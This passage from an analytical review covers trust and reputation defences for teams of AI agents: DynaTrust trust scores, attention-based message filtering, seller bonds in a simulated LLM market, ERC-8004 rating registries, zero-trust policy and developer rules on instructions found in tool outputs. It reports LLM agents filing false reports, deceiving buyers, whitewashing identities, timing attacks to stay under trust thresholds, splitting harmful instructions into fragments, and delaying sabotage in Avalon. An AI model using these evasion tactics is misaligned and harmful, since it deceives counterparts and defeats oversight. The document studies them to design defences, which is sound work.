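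### Penalties that grow

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied penalties among agents that can report each other for breaking rules. The agents competed at marketing products, running chatbots or fishing in a shared lake. Some of the models had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to these tasks. In the marketing and chatbot settings, those models filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. When a single report was enough to remove an agent in those two settings, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

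To make false reports less effective, the researchers scored each agent on the reliability of its reports, counting false reports more heavily than accurate ones. As the table shows, a fixed penalty lets an agent keep a steady score while still sending false reports. If each false report counts three times, an agent whose reports are false half the time settles at a score of 0.25. The researchers therefore made the second false report count twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. This version beat a score with equal weights in 10 of 12 combinations of setting and attacker.

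Growing penalties would also catch a careful attacker in DynaTrust. Suppose an agent attacks once after every 22 good acts. With the penalty Ψ fixed at 50, its score never falls below 0.3. If the penalty instead starts at 10 and grows by 10 with each bad act, the tenth bad act isolates the agent. But an honest agent that errs in 2% of its acts would also fall below 0.3, at about its 1,100th act. Salehi-Abari and White's defence against confidence tricksters has the same drawback. The consequences are milder in Ye and Steinhardt's system, where a false report only reduces the weight of an agent's later reports.

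They also tried removing any agent whose report a checker rejected. This did best in several settings with aggressive attackers, but in one setting it separated bad agents from good ones less well than random removal did.

### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write code. They mixed standard programming problems with attack prompts at a ratio of five to one and made some of the programming agents sleepers. They used four frameworks for building agent teams (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five language models. The figures for blocked attacks exclude those the models refused on their own.

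| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Screening only | 7% | 1.3% | – |
| Jury only | 41% | 14.9% | – |
| DynaTrust without score updates | 80% | 6.6% | – |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |

DynaTrust blocked most attacks and barely reduced the number of programming tasks solved. Most of this protection didn't depend on updating the scores, since the system blocked 80% of attacks without updates. Updating the scores raised that share to 92.4% and cut false alarms by about two thirds.

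The paper doesn't explain why screening and a jury together do so much better than either alone. As described, screening only determines which messages the jury sees, so it shouldn't help the jury catch more attacks. The version without score updates may still have isolated agents in some way, which would have stopped their later attacks.

The last row shows the effect of an extremely high Ψ. For every 500 programming tasks and 100 attacks, isolating agents after one failed check stops 2.4 more attacks than DynaTrust but leaves 92 more tasks unsolved. Isolating agents this quickly is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more damage than leaving about 38 tasks unsolved. That much damage is unlikely from a bug that a later test would find, but quite possible from code that deletes a customer database.

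Li and colleagues also compared DynaTrust with AgentShield, which blocked only 48.7% of attacks. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentShield under its newer name. The system keeps no trust scores and checks the agents in the most influential network positions, by default the top 30%. Several small models review each output from these agents, and if any of them flags it, a panel of stronger models votes on it. When the panel finds an error, the system traces it back through earlier agents.

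The defence's designers tested it on questions about facts, common sense and mathematics, where attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points and the defence restored 19.8 of them. It may have done worse on the programming tasks partly because it doesn't check an attacker outside the top 30% unless the attacker's bad output reaches an agent in that group. The comparison with DynaTrust therefore doesn't isolate the value of keeping a record. The rows with and without score updates are better evidence of that value.

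### An attacker that knows the rule

The attack prompts in these tests arrived at random, in about one request in six, so no attacker timed its attacks by its trust score. At that rate an agent has five good acts for each bad one, and its score settles at 5/(5 + Ψ), which is below 0.3 only if Ψ is above 11.7. An attacker that knew Ψ could attack just rarely enough to stay in the team, much as Abedini and colleagues' adaptive attacker timed its good behaviour to a test period.

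In a longer example, with 100 turns and 20 attacks, DynaTrust took 69 turns to isolate an agent that was attacking from early on. The agent's score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34, recovered a little each time, and reached 0.226 at turn 69. Li and colleagues present the delay as useful tolerance of occasional lapses, even though the lapses in this run were attacks.

The figures also don't fit a single penalty. If each good act counts once, the agent could avoid isolation after a bad act at turn 7 only if the penalty was 14 or less. Its trust score could fall from at least 0.3 to 0.226 in one step at turn 69, after some 50 good acts, only if the penalty was more than 50. DynaTrust also weights each act by how critical the task is, so the last attack may have counted for more. The paper doesn't give those weights or Ψ, so readers can't calculate how many attacks the system would tolerate.

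### What happens before the score moves

If the jury catches an agent's first attack, it blocks the instruction and no harm follows. If the screening or the jury misses the attack, the instruction goes through, and the system records it as a good act. A successful attack therefore raises the agent's trust score, which falls only after an attack has already failed.

Suppose the team catches 80% of attacks, which is its rate without score updates. If isolation takes five catches, as it does after 20 good acts with Ψ = 10, an average of 1.25 attacks succeed before the agent is isolated. If isolation takes one catch, the average is 0.25. A higher Ψ reduces repeated attacks, but only better inspection can make the first attack less likely to succeed.

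In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of language-model teams. They point out that prevention has to happen before the harm becomes irreversible, and they found much less research on recovering from attacks than on how attacks spread. Recovery is difficult because the attacker's influence can remain in other agents' memories, in files and in permissions already passed on. DynaTrust discards the isolated agent's memory, but its description includes no step for checking the code that agent already delivered or its teammates' memories.

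### Scoring the message instead of the agent

Another approach is to judge each message on its own merits. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) do this by examining a language model's *attention heads*, the components that calculate how much weight to give each word, as the model reads the message. They found that untrustworthy messages tend to draw more attention than sound ones, and that different faults show up in different heads.

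They built more than 20,000 example messages, most of them with exactly one of six faults: false facts, bad logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording or poor writing. They then trained a simple statistical classifier for each fault, using the attention patterns of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. If a message scores above the threshold for any fault, the system blocks it. When the factual score is uncertain, a second model checks the claim with a web search.

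The researchers tested the method, which they call A-Trust, against four kinds of attack on teams that answered questions, solved mathematics problems or wrote code. It caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages when there was no attack. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones and took about 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for A-Trust.

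The largest improvement was against an attack that rewrites messages to make the team refuse its task. The attack worked in 74% to 95% of cases without a defence and in 14% to 25% with A-Trust. He et al. write that filtering lowered accuracy by less than 2% when there was no attack, but their results show losses of 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

An agent gains less from a good record here because the filter applies the same thresholds to every sender. After 1,000 honest messages, a harmful one is about as likely to be blocked as on the first day, so in this respect the filter's caution is fixed. DynaTrust also keeps screening an agent after 1,000 good acts, but that record lets the agent make dozens of failed attacks without being isolated and can get it a place on the jury.

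He and colleagues also tested keeping a record for each agent, which can only add protection. The system removed any agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries had been flagged. This removed every attacker and no honest agent. It cut the success rate of the refusal attack to 2.5% or less but made little difference to the other three attacks. The attackers in this test also kept attacking. If an agent attacked in half its messages, only about 46% of all its messages would be flagged, so it would probably stay in the team, although the filter would still block most of its attacks.

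The researchers only discuss attackers that know about the system. They argue that an attacker would need access to the system to design messages that get past it, and they consider such access unrealistic. But they released their code and examples, and the model is public, so an attacker could build a copy and practise on it.

Tests of a different defence suggest that such knowledge helps attackers. *ATrust* (2026), despite the similar name, describes a separate system that decides which outside information an agent should trust. Ordinary attacks succeeded against the system 3.6% of the time. When attackers added a sentence saying that the sources that followed were all trusted and useful, the rate rose to 12.1%, still far below the 50.2% without any defence.

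Judging messages one at a time also fails when the harm is spread across several. Yang and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful instruction into fragments that each look innocent. They add that harmless-looking messages can hide coordination between agents, so a group's agreement may not be independent evidence. Li and colleagues give split attacks as a reason to track each agent's history, but a history of message scores doesn't solve the problem, because DynaTrust would count each innocent-looking fragment as a good act. A defence would have to examine the fragments together.

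A system can also use trust to decide what an agent may see. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) assigns access levels to agents and information. If an agent misuses information, it immediately loses access to everything at that level. To move up a level, it needs a trust score above a threshold such as 0.98 over its last 100 operations. Operations on sensitive information count for more, so it is harder to earn promotion through trivial work. If all operations counted equally, one violation in the last 100 would still leave a score just above 0.98.

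## A market of AI agents where sellers can post a bond

A buyer has less to fear from patient deceivers when sellers post a bond that they lose if somebody proves they lied. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested bonds in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market where ten sellers and ten buyers, all language models, trade for ten rounds. Each seller knows the quality of its products, but buyers see only the advertised quality, the price, the seller's ratings and whether the product comes with a bond. They learn the true quality after paying.

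### What each sale earns

All prices in the market are fixed. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4.

| Sale | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high with a bond, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

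A seller can attach an $8 bond to a claim of high quality. A buyer that receives low quality can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and it collects the $8 if it wins. A truthful seller gets the whole bond back.

Without bonds, sellers earn the most per sale by passing off low-quality products as high-quality, and low-quality products are also cheaper to make. Each seller can spend $18 per round, enough for four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones. Selling four high-quality products honestly earns $16, while selling nine low-quality ones as high-quality earns $54.

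### How often buyers have to challenge

Suppose buyers challenge a share p of the bonded sales in which they were deceived. Deceiving with a bond then earns 6 − 8p dollars per sale on average. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, so deception earns less when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 25%

This threshold applies to a seller that can sell a fixed number of products. In the simulation, sellers were limited by their budget, and low-quality products used less of it. A dollar spent on honest high-quality production earns $1, while a dollar spent on deception earns (6 − 8p)/2, so deception earns less only if buyers challenge more than 50% of the time.

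Buyers have good reason to challenge that often. A cheated buyer can see that the quality is low, and challenging gets it $8 for a $1 fee. Even a buyer that couldn't judge quality would expect to gain from challenging whenever it thought the chance of deception was above one in eight.

The bond's main weakness is that it is optional. A seller that lies without posting one still earns $6, so bonds protect buyers only if buyers avoid sellers that claim high quality without posting a bond. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers do this, honest sellers post bonds and deceivers can't sell anything.

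### What sellers said they would exploit

The researchers interviewed every seller in every round of a market that had only ratings. They kept the interviews out of the sellers' memories so that the questions wouldn't influence later decisions. Each question described a weakness of the rating system and offered two answers, one of which was to exploit it.

| Weakness | Sellers choosing to exploit it |
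|---|---|
| The market is closing, so a bad reputation has no consequences | 100% |
| A seller can return under a new identity | 63% |
| Buyers have no ratings to go by at the start | 43% |
| A seller can cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | 16% |

These percentages probably overstate what the sellers would do. The questions were hypothetical, and the one about new identities told sellers that their own fraud had earned them many bad reviews, whether or not it had. The one about price cuts described something sellers in this market couldn't do. The lowest figure came from the only question that gave sellers the option to "act dishonestly", so the wording may have mattered as much as the weakness itself.

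The sellers' actions are better evidence. In the same runs, about 26% of the products they listed were low quality but advertised as high quality, and they took a new identity in about 11 of every 100 decisions. Nobody had told them to deceive, but their instructions made profit their only goal and explicitly allowed them to advertise any quality.

### Results with and without bonds

A separate comparison measured what happened when sellers could post bonds. The figures are averages per run. A buyer's gain is the value of what it received minus the price.

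| | Ratings only | Ratings and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from 13% of all sales to 3%, and both sides were better off. Most of the buyers' improvement came from additional honest trade. They gained $709 more in total, of which the extra high-quality sales account for $594 and the drop in deception for only $127. (A small fall in honest low-quality sales cost them $12.)

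No seller seems to have lost a bond. The sellers' profit figures and the buyers' figures add up only if every deceptive sale earned the seller the full $6 and cost the buyer the full $4. Either the sellers posted no bond when they lied, or the buyers they cheated never challenged them successfully. The experiment shows that sellers became more honest when they could post bonds, but it doesn't test whether buyers would enforce them.

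The experiment also wasn't a fair test of ratings. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer in both markets, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Ratings alone might work better in a market where buyers avoided badly rated sellers. Given these incentives, a seller that cared only about profit would have deceived every time in the market without bonds, so a deception rate of 13% was fairly restrained.

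The researchers ran each condition five times, always with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The fall in deceptive sales is about three times its standard error, a measure of chance variation, so it is unlikely to be luck. The size of the fall is much less certain, because sellers listed an average of 132 deceptive products in the runs with interviews, which also used ratings alone, compared with 46 here. A more capable model might also lie and leave the bond off. However, Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which bonds also reduced cheating when language models sold to human buyers.

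### When sellers hear bad news

The researchers also tested whether bonds still worked when sellers were under financial pressure. At the start of each run they posted a message to the sellers about higher platform fees, an urgent loan payment or competitors cutting their prices. The average numbers of deceptive sales per run were:

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
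| Urgent loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

In the price war, bonds barely reduced deception, and the difference of 1.8 could easily be due to chance. Buyers still gained more with bonds, $1,450 compared with $1,351. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes profit margins, making honesty less attractive. But the message changed no prices or costs in the simulation, and losing a bond would have cost just as much as before. If the effect is real, the sellers were responding to the story rather than to their actual incentives. A designer who relies on bonds to restrain language models should therefore test them with different wordings as well as different payoffs.

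Pressure didn't increase deception under ratings alone. The sellers that received bad news made fewer than 10 deceptive sales per run, compared with 45.8 in the earlier test. Unlike the earlier sellers, they could also message one another, which may have changed their behaviour. Whatever the cause, the drop in deception was at least as large as the one bonds produced in the main comparison.

### Buying without judging the seller's character

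A bond changes what the buyer has to know. With ratings alone, a buyer gains $4 from an honest high-quality sale and loses $4 from a deceptive one, so buying is worthwhile only if the seller is more than 50% likely to be honest. The buyer has to estimate that likelihood from the seller's record, which can mislead because a patient deceiver may sell honestly for a while before cheating.

With a bond, the buyer gains $4 if the seller is honest and $3 if the seller lies and the buyer challenges. Both are more than the $1 from an honest low-quality purchase, so the buyer could accept an offer even from a seller it fully expected to cheat.

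This protection works from the first sale. A newcomer that posts $8 is as safe to buy from as a seller with 49 clean sales. A good record doesn't reduce the next bond, so a deceiver gains nothing by building up a record before cheating. Whitewashing, or returning under a new name, doesn't help either, because the cheat would still lose its bond. The buyer uses fixed caution but avoids the usual expense, because honest sellers get their money back and the buyer pays only when it challenges.

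The buyer still has to trust whoever holds the bond and decides the disputes. In TruthMarketTwin, the rules resolve every challenge correctly. A real judge would make mistakes, and dishonest buyers could exploit those mistakes. With a $1 fee and an $8 prize, false complaints are profitable on average if the judge accepts more than one in eight.

### When a bond is too small

A bond discourages deception if the expected loss exceeds the extra profit:

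chance of losing the bond × size of the bond > extra profit from deceiving

In the simulated market, the extra profit is $2 per sale, which gives the 25% threshold again. If an agent with access to a payment account could steal $10,000 and had a 50% chance of being caught, the bond would have to be more than $20,000 to deter the theft.

The victim's loss may also be far larger than the deceiver's profit. If somebody could sell a stolen medical record for $10, a bond of $100 might discourage the theft. But if the theft happens anyway, $100 may not come close to repairing the harm to the patient. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of ways AI agents can establish trust, Hu and Rong (2025) also point out that a malicious agent may be willing to lose its bond to do damage. The agent forfeits the money only after the harm is done, so a bond can't replace withholding permission when the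 harm is irreversible.

### Harm that nobody can prove

Every buyer in TruthMarketTwin sees a product's true quality immediately after buying it, but buyers of many services don't. If buyers could prove only one deception in ten, an $8 bond would cost a deceiver an average of 80 cents per sale. Deceiving would then earn $5.20, more than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the bond would have to exceed $20 to make honesty more profitable. A purchasing agent might never discover that a price list left out the cheapest supplier, and no bond is large enough to deter a deception that has no chance of being proved.

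The rules also have to cover honest mistakes. Hu and Rong warn that taking bonds for accidents can drive honest agents away, while taking them only for deliberate harm leaves carelessness unpunished. Losses from accidents grow with the size of the bond. An agent that makes a provable mistake in 2% of its deals loses an average of 16 cents per deal with an $8 bond, but $400 with a $20,000 bond, which few ordinary services could absorb.

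### Agents without money

An AI agent may have no assets of its own, so its owner has to provide the bond. In the simulated market, a seller needs $4 to make a high-quality product, or $12 to make one and back it with a bond. If the bond had to come out of the seller's $18 budget, it could offer one bonded high-quality product per round instead of four unbonded ones. Sellers in the bond condition sold an average of 3.6 honest high-quality products per round, so either many of those had no bond or the bonds didn't use up the budget. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cost of tying up money in bonds.

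Hu and Rong note that large bonds favour wealthy participants and can keep others out. They suggest small bonds for minor tasks, larger ones for tasks that could do more harm, and insurance pools that cover agents' failures. Insurance would help an honest agent with little money. But an insurer that charges everyone the same premium will attract cheats, so the insurer, instead of the buyer, has to judge which agents are likely to deceive.

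### Agent registries and payment protocols in 2026

The standards that AI agents use to find and pay each other have mostly left bonds out. Hu and Rong examined several of these standards in November 2025. Google's A2A, a standard for communication between agents, relied on agents' descriptions of themselves and on each company's own access controls. AP2, a payment standard from Google, PayPal and others, required an agent to present a signed authorisation from its user, which could include a spending limit. Neither standard specified a shared reputation system or a bond.

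*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compares five standards and finds that only ERC-8004 is designed to establish which agents can be trusted. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries on blockchains: one for agents' identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of their work. A validator can check a job by repeating it and can stake money on its verdict. Whoever runs the checks sets the rules for when the validator forfeits that money. In TruthMarketTwin, the seller puts up the money instead.

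The registries for identities and ratings came into use first. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied them on three blockchains from their launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations but no working registry for independent checks, so the part of ERC-8004 that could put money at stake wasn't available there. The ratings were in poor shape:

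| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as part of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

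The researchers flagged accounts that had received their first funds from the same source. This method can overcount, because unrelated people may get their first funds from the same exchange. But the findings that the ratings lack evidence and that fake ones are cheap don't depend on this method.

A single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The registry also accepted numbers far outside the normal range. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. Using the median instead of the average would stop that attack, but not one that uses ratings from thousands of accounts.

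Tomašev and colleagues list a tamper-proof blockchain record of task outcomes as one way to build a reputation. Such a record prevents anyone from deleting a bad rating, but it can't show whether a rating describes a real job. One draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* partly addressed this problem by requiring an agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it, though the draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The registry that Xiong and colleagues studied had no such rule, so any account except the owner's or operator's could rate an agent. However, a dishonest agent could exploit an authorisation rule by authorising its accomplices and refusing its victims.

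ERC-8004 has kept growing. 0G Labs (2026), a company with its own blockchain, wrote in July that it had deployed the identity and rating registries and that the proposal was still a draft. *Where anyone was rated*, a page from ASPERN, a company that sells data about agents, counted 2.36 million registrations by early December 2026. Ten accounts had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings. 92% of the rated agents had been rated by only one account, so a buyer that relaxed its checks because of an agent's rating would usually be relying on the opinion of one stranger.

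Other projects are still drafts. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a way to confirm an agent's identity, which makes it easier to hold the agent to its record but doesn't show whether it is honest. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026) proposes a trust score between 0 and 1 that a governing authority would certify. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* would combine ratings from many sources into one score that anyone can recalculate. Recalculating it would expose arithmetic errors, but the score would still depend on the honesty of the original raters.

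Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. They also want the cost of changing a score to rise with the value of the business that depends on it. For example, raters could post a stake, like a seller's bond, that they lose if a rating turns out to be false. Hu and Rong would let reputation influence an agent's ranking and how often others check it, but never replace basic safeguards. That limit is sensible because fake ratings cost a few cents or less.

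In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer describes AgentChain, a system for buying computation. The client deposits the payment, and the worker posts a bond before returning a result. Anyone can then dispute the result during a set period. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which takes about 11 rounds for four billion steps. The system checks that step, and the side that is wrong loses its money. This works well for a calculation that others can repeat exactly, but it can't show whether an agent gave honest advice or kept a copy of the client's data.

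## Written rules for how AI agents should treat other agents

An AI agent often has to deal with an unfamiliar agent that has no reliable ratings and has not posted a bond. Its behaviour then depends largely on rules written in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes advice on how an organisation's computer systems should decide who may use which resources. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave, including whose instructions they should follow. These rules differ in how much a counterpart's good record can change the way an agent treats it.

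### Zero trust: a separate decision for every request

Many company networks used to trust any device that connected from inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020) gives requests from the company's own network no advantage over others. A component called the policy engine decides whether to grant each request, and gateways in front of the company's files and services enforce the decision. The requester can be a person or a program, so the scheme can also cover AI agents. NIST's later guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, describes example systems that follow the same principles and that organisations can adopt voluntarily.

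The procedure that the policy engine follows is the *trust algorithm*. It draws on five kinds of information:

- the request itself, including what software the requester is running
- who is asking, what privileges they have and, in some versions, how they have behaved before
- the condition of the device
- the minimum requirements for using that file or service
- reports of current threats

In the criteria-based form, the organisation lists conditions for each resource, and the requester must meet all of them. In the score-based form, the system gives each kind of information a weight, adds up the results and grants the request if the total is above the threshold for that resource. If the total is too low, the system refuses or grants less than requested, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

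Suppose a company gives identity a weight of 40%, the device 30% and past behaviour 30%, and sets the threshold for its payment system at 0.8. Its criteria-based alternative requires a verified identity and an up-to-date device. Every requester in this table has a verified identity, which scores 1:

| Requester | Device | Record | Total score | Score-based decision | Criteria-based decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
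| Old partner, up-to-date device | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Grant | Grant |
| Old partner, outdated device | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | Grant | Refuse |
| Newcomer, up-to-date device | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Grant | Grant |
| Newcomer, outdated device | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | Refuse or reduce | Refuse |

Under the score-based form, a good record makes up for an outdated device. This is risky because an outdated device is easier to take over, and whoever takes it over inherits the partner's record. Under the criteria-based form, the partner must meet every criterion, however good its record is. A company can also combine the two by checking a few criteria first and using a score for the rest.

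NIST also distinguishes singular algorithms, which evaluate each request on its own, from contextual ones, which also use the requester's recent history. NIST prefers contextual algorithms where the available systems allow them, mainly because they can detect misuse of a legitimate account. In one example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the system raises an alert if the number suddenly exceeds 100. A singular algorithm might miss this because the employee has permission to open each record.

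In this scheme, a good history mostly makes access more convenient. NIST warns that a system becomes hard to use if it repeatedly asks people to prove their identity while they behave as usual, so someone with a normal pattern can expect fewer interruptions. Basic privileges depend on the person's role and the organisation's needs. An accountant with a spotless record doesn't gain access to medical files, and may still face extra checks when logging in at midnight from an unfamiliar place.

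A patient deceiver can still get around a check based on past behavior by staying just below the alert level. If the alert triggers at 100 records a day, a thief using the account could copy nearly 2,000 records in 20 working days, when the employee would normally have opened about 500. If the system keeps recalculating what is normal, the thief could start at 30 records a day and open 5% more each day, passing 100 after 25 days without any sudden jump. A fixed daily maximum would prevent this, but it would occasionally stop an employee who is having an unusually busy day.

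### Anthropic: trust in information, but no obedience

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It classifies the parties Claude deals with by role. Claude should give weight to instructions from its *principals*, who are Anthropic, the businesses and developers that build on Claude (operators), and users. An AI agent negotiating on someone else's behalf is a non-principal, even if it is another copy of Claude.

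An AI agent can also be a principal. If one copy of Claude directs several others, it acts as their operator or user, and they should treat its instructions accordingly. What they send back is only information, so if one of them returns a report containing the words "now delete the old files", the directing copy does not need to follow that instruction.

Claude should be courteous to other agents if they are courteous too, and it can treat them with suspicion if it becomes clear that they are adversarial or have bad intentions. It may also rely more on some sources than on others. In Anthropic's example, Claude can reasonably trust the results of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of a low-quality website.

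The rules on authority don't change with how trustworthy another agent seems. Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from an agent that isn't one of its principals, and it should treat any instruction inside a document, search result or tool output as information, however reliable the source. If an agent has long supplied accurate price lists, Claude can be more confident in the next one, but the agent still has no authority to tell Claude what to buy.

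This separation between believing an agent and obeying it helps against a patient deceiver, because even if Claude comes to believe the deceiver, it gains no authority to instruct Claude. Suspicion alone would come too late to stop such an agent. But if Claude believes a false price list, its own user may still approve a bad purchase, and the deceiver gets what it wanted without giving an instruction.

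The constitution leaves a lot to judgment. Its passage on other agents doesn't specify how much evidence should make Claude suspicious, or how an agent that made an honest mistake could regain Claude's trust. The rules above cover communication between agents and models only briefly, but the LessWrong post *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* goes too far in saying that the document doesn't really consider it. Anthropic writes that it will probably give more detailed guidance on systems in which several models work together.

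### OpenAI: authority depends on the source

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) sets out how the company's models should behave. Its central rule is the *chain of command*, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In an earlier 2025 version, the order was platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Platform rules come from OpenAI, and guidelines are defaults that developers and users can change.

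A partner agent that works for another company isn't OpenAI, the developer or the user, so under this order its messages would count as untrusted text and couldn't override an instruction from any of those three. Good behaviour doesn't move a source up the order. A user can still let the model act on some of a partner's requests, for example by telling it to pay the partner's invoices up to a certain amount. The model then acts on those requests because of the user's instruction, which the user can withdraw.

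The chain of command also covers instructions that leave details open. An agent should fill these in itself while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world, so it has some freedom to respond to how a partner behaves. For example, it could ask for a second quote after receiving a strange one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the Model Spec on 18 August. Apart from some small edits, the listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about a model's limits, not other agents.

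### One payment request under the three sets of rules

Suppose a partner agent has completed 49 jobs for a company's purchasing agent, always within an agreed limit of $500 per job. It now asks for $800 and says its costs have risen.

Under NIST's approach, the answer depends on how the company set up its payment system. If "no more than $500 without a manager's approval" is a criterion, the gateway stops the payment regardless of the partner's record. If the company uses only a score, the partner's good record could raise the score enough to let the payment through. A contextual algorithm may still require further proof because the request is 60% above the limit that every earlier job stayed within. The system could also pay $500 and hold the other $300 until a manager decides.

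If the purchasing agent runs on Claude, the partner is a non-principal and its request is information. Claude can use the record to judge whether the explanation is plausible, and it can recommend the payment to its user. But Claude's principals set the limit, so only they can raise it. If the partner adds that the user has already agreed, Claude should check with the user. Anthropic similarly warns about unverified messages that appear to come from Anthropic.

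An agent that follows OpenAI's chain of command should also ask before paying more than the limit, though the reasoning takes fewer steps. The user or developer set the limit, the partner ranks below both, and the agent has to control its effects on the outside world, which include payments.

The main practical difference is that a gateway enforces the limit outside the model, so it can refuse an $800 payment even if the partner has talked the purchasing agent into making it. The two developers' documents describe how a model ought to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A company should therefore also enforce easily defined limits, such as payment limits, outside the model. NIST warns that an administrator with access to the gateway's rules could change them by mistake or without approval, and recommends logging and auditing every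 change.

Asking the manager is also cheap. If it takes $5 of the manager's time and a dishonest request would cost the company an extra $300, asking is worthwhile when more than one in 60 such requests (about 1.7%) is dishonest. The Beta rule puts the partner's failure rate at 1.96% after 49 clean jobs, so even a company that fully trusted the record would do slightly better to ask. The true risk is probably higher for an unusually large request.

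### How models form trust without a score

Rules like these matter because, in some tests, language models have followed harmful requests from peer agents after refusing the same requests from other sources. In the discussion experiments described earlier, the system's owner supplied trust scores and told the agents how to use them. Other researchers have let models assess each other.

In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025), one model carried out 14 connected consulting tasks for a startup while another supervised it. Random events put the first model under pressure, for example by removing part of the data it needed. After each attempt, the supervisor updated its rating of how much it trusted the first model, on a scale from −1 to 1 that started at 0. A separate model then reviewed the full history for deception.

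Across the 11 models tested in the working role, deception consistently lowered the supervisor's trust, even when the work still looked good. A supervisor can therefore respond to deception without a formula for counting outcomes. But the experiment doesn't show that lower trust would protect anyone, because a task counted as finished when the supervisor was satisfied with the work, however little it trusted the worker. The separate check also found chains of deception that became visible only over many steps, which a supervisor looking at one task at a time could miss.

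#### Reputations in repeated games of Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) tested whether reputations affect what models do. Copies of GPT-5.1 played Avalon, a game in which good players try to complete three of five missions and hidden evil players try to stop them. In the five-player version, two players are evil. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes on it. The chosen players then secretly support or sabotage the mission, and a single sabotage makes it fail.

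All roles became public after each game, and the players wrote notes about each other that they could read in later games. In a series of 50 games with the same five players, Ellawela measured reputation by counting favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Over the remaining games, the two players with the best reputations got 150 places on mission teams, 46% more than the 103 for the two with the worst. The difference was 38% without the places that leaders gave themselves.

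This result is striking because the game assigned roles at random each time. A player who had been good in ten games still had a 40% chance of being evil in the eleventh, the same as anyone else. Memory could still help players recognise how someone behaves in each role. In their notes, players described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. But they wrote these notes after learning the roles, so some of the difference may be hindsight.

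The size of the reputation effect is uncertain because the comparison covers only four players in one series and doesn't adjust for who happened to be good in the later games. Some players did recognise the risk of relying on reputation. In game 35, for example, Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player was evil this time.

Ellawela ran 18 further games that varied how much the models reasoned before acting. Evil players let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 9 of the 12 games with medium or high reasoning (75%). They did so in none of the six games with low reasoning, but in 27 of 76 other five-player games at that level (36%). The strategy was slightly more common with medium reasoning than with high, so its use didn't rise steadily with more reasoning, and 12 games are too few for a precise estimate.

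Patience makes early cooperation less informative. Take a mission that only one player could have sabotaged, and suppose the other players start with a 40% suspicion that this player is evil:

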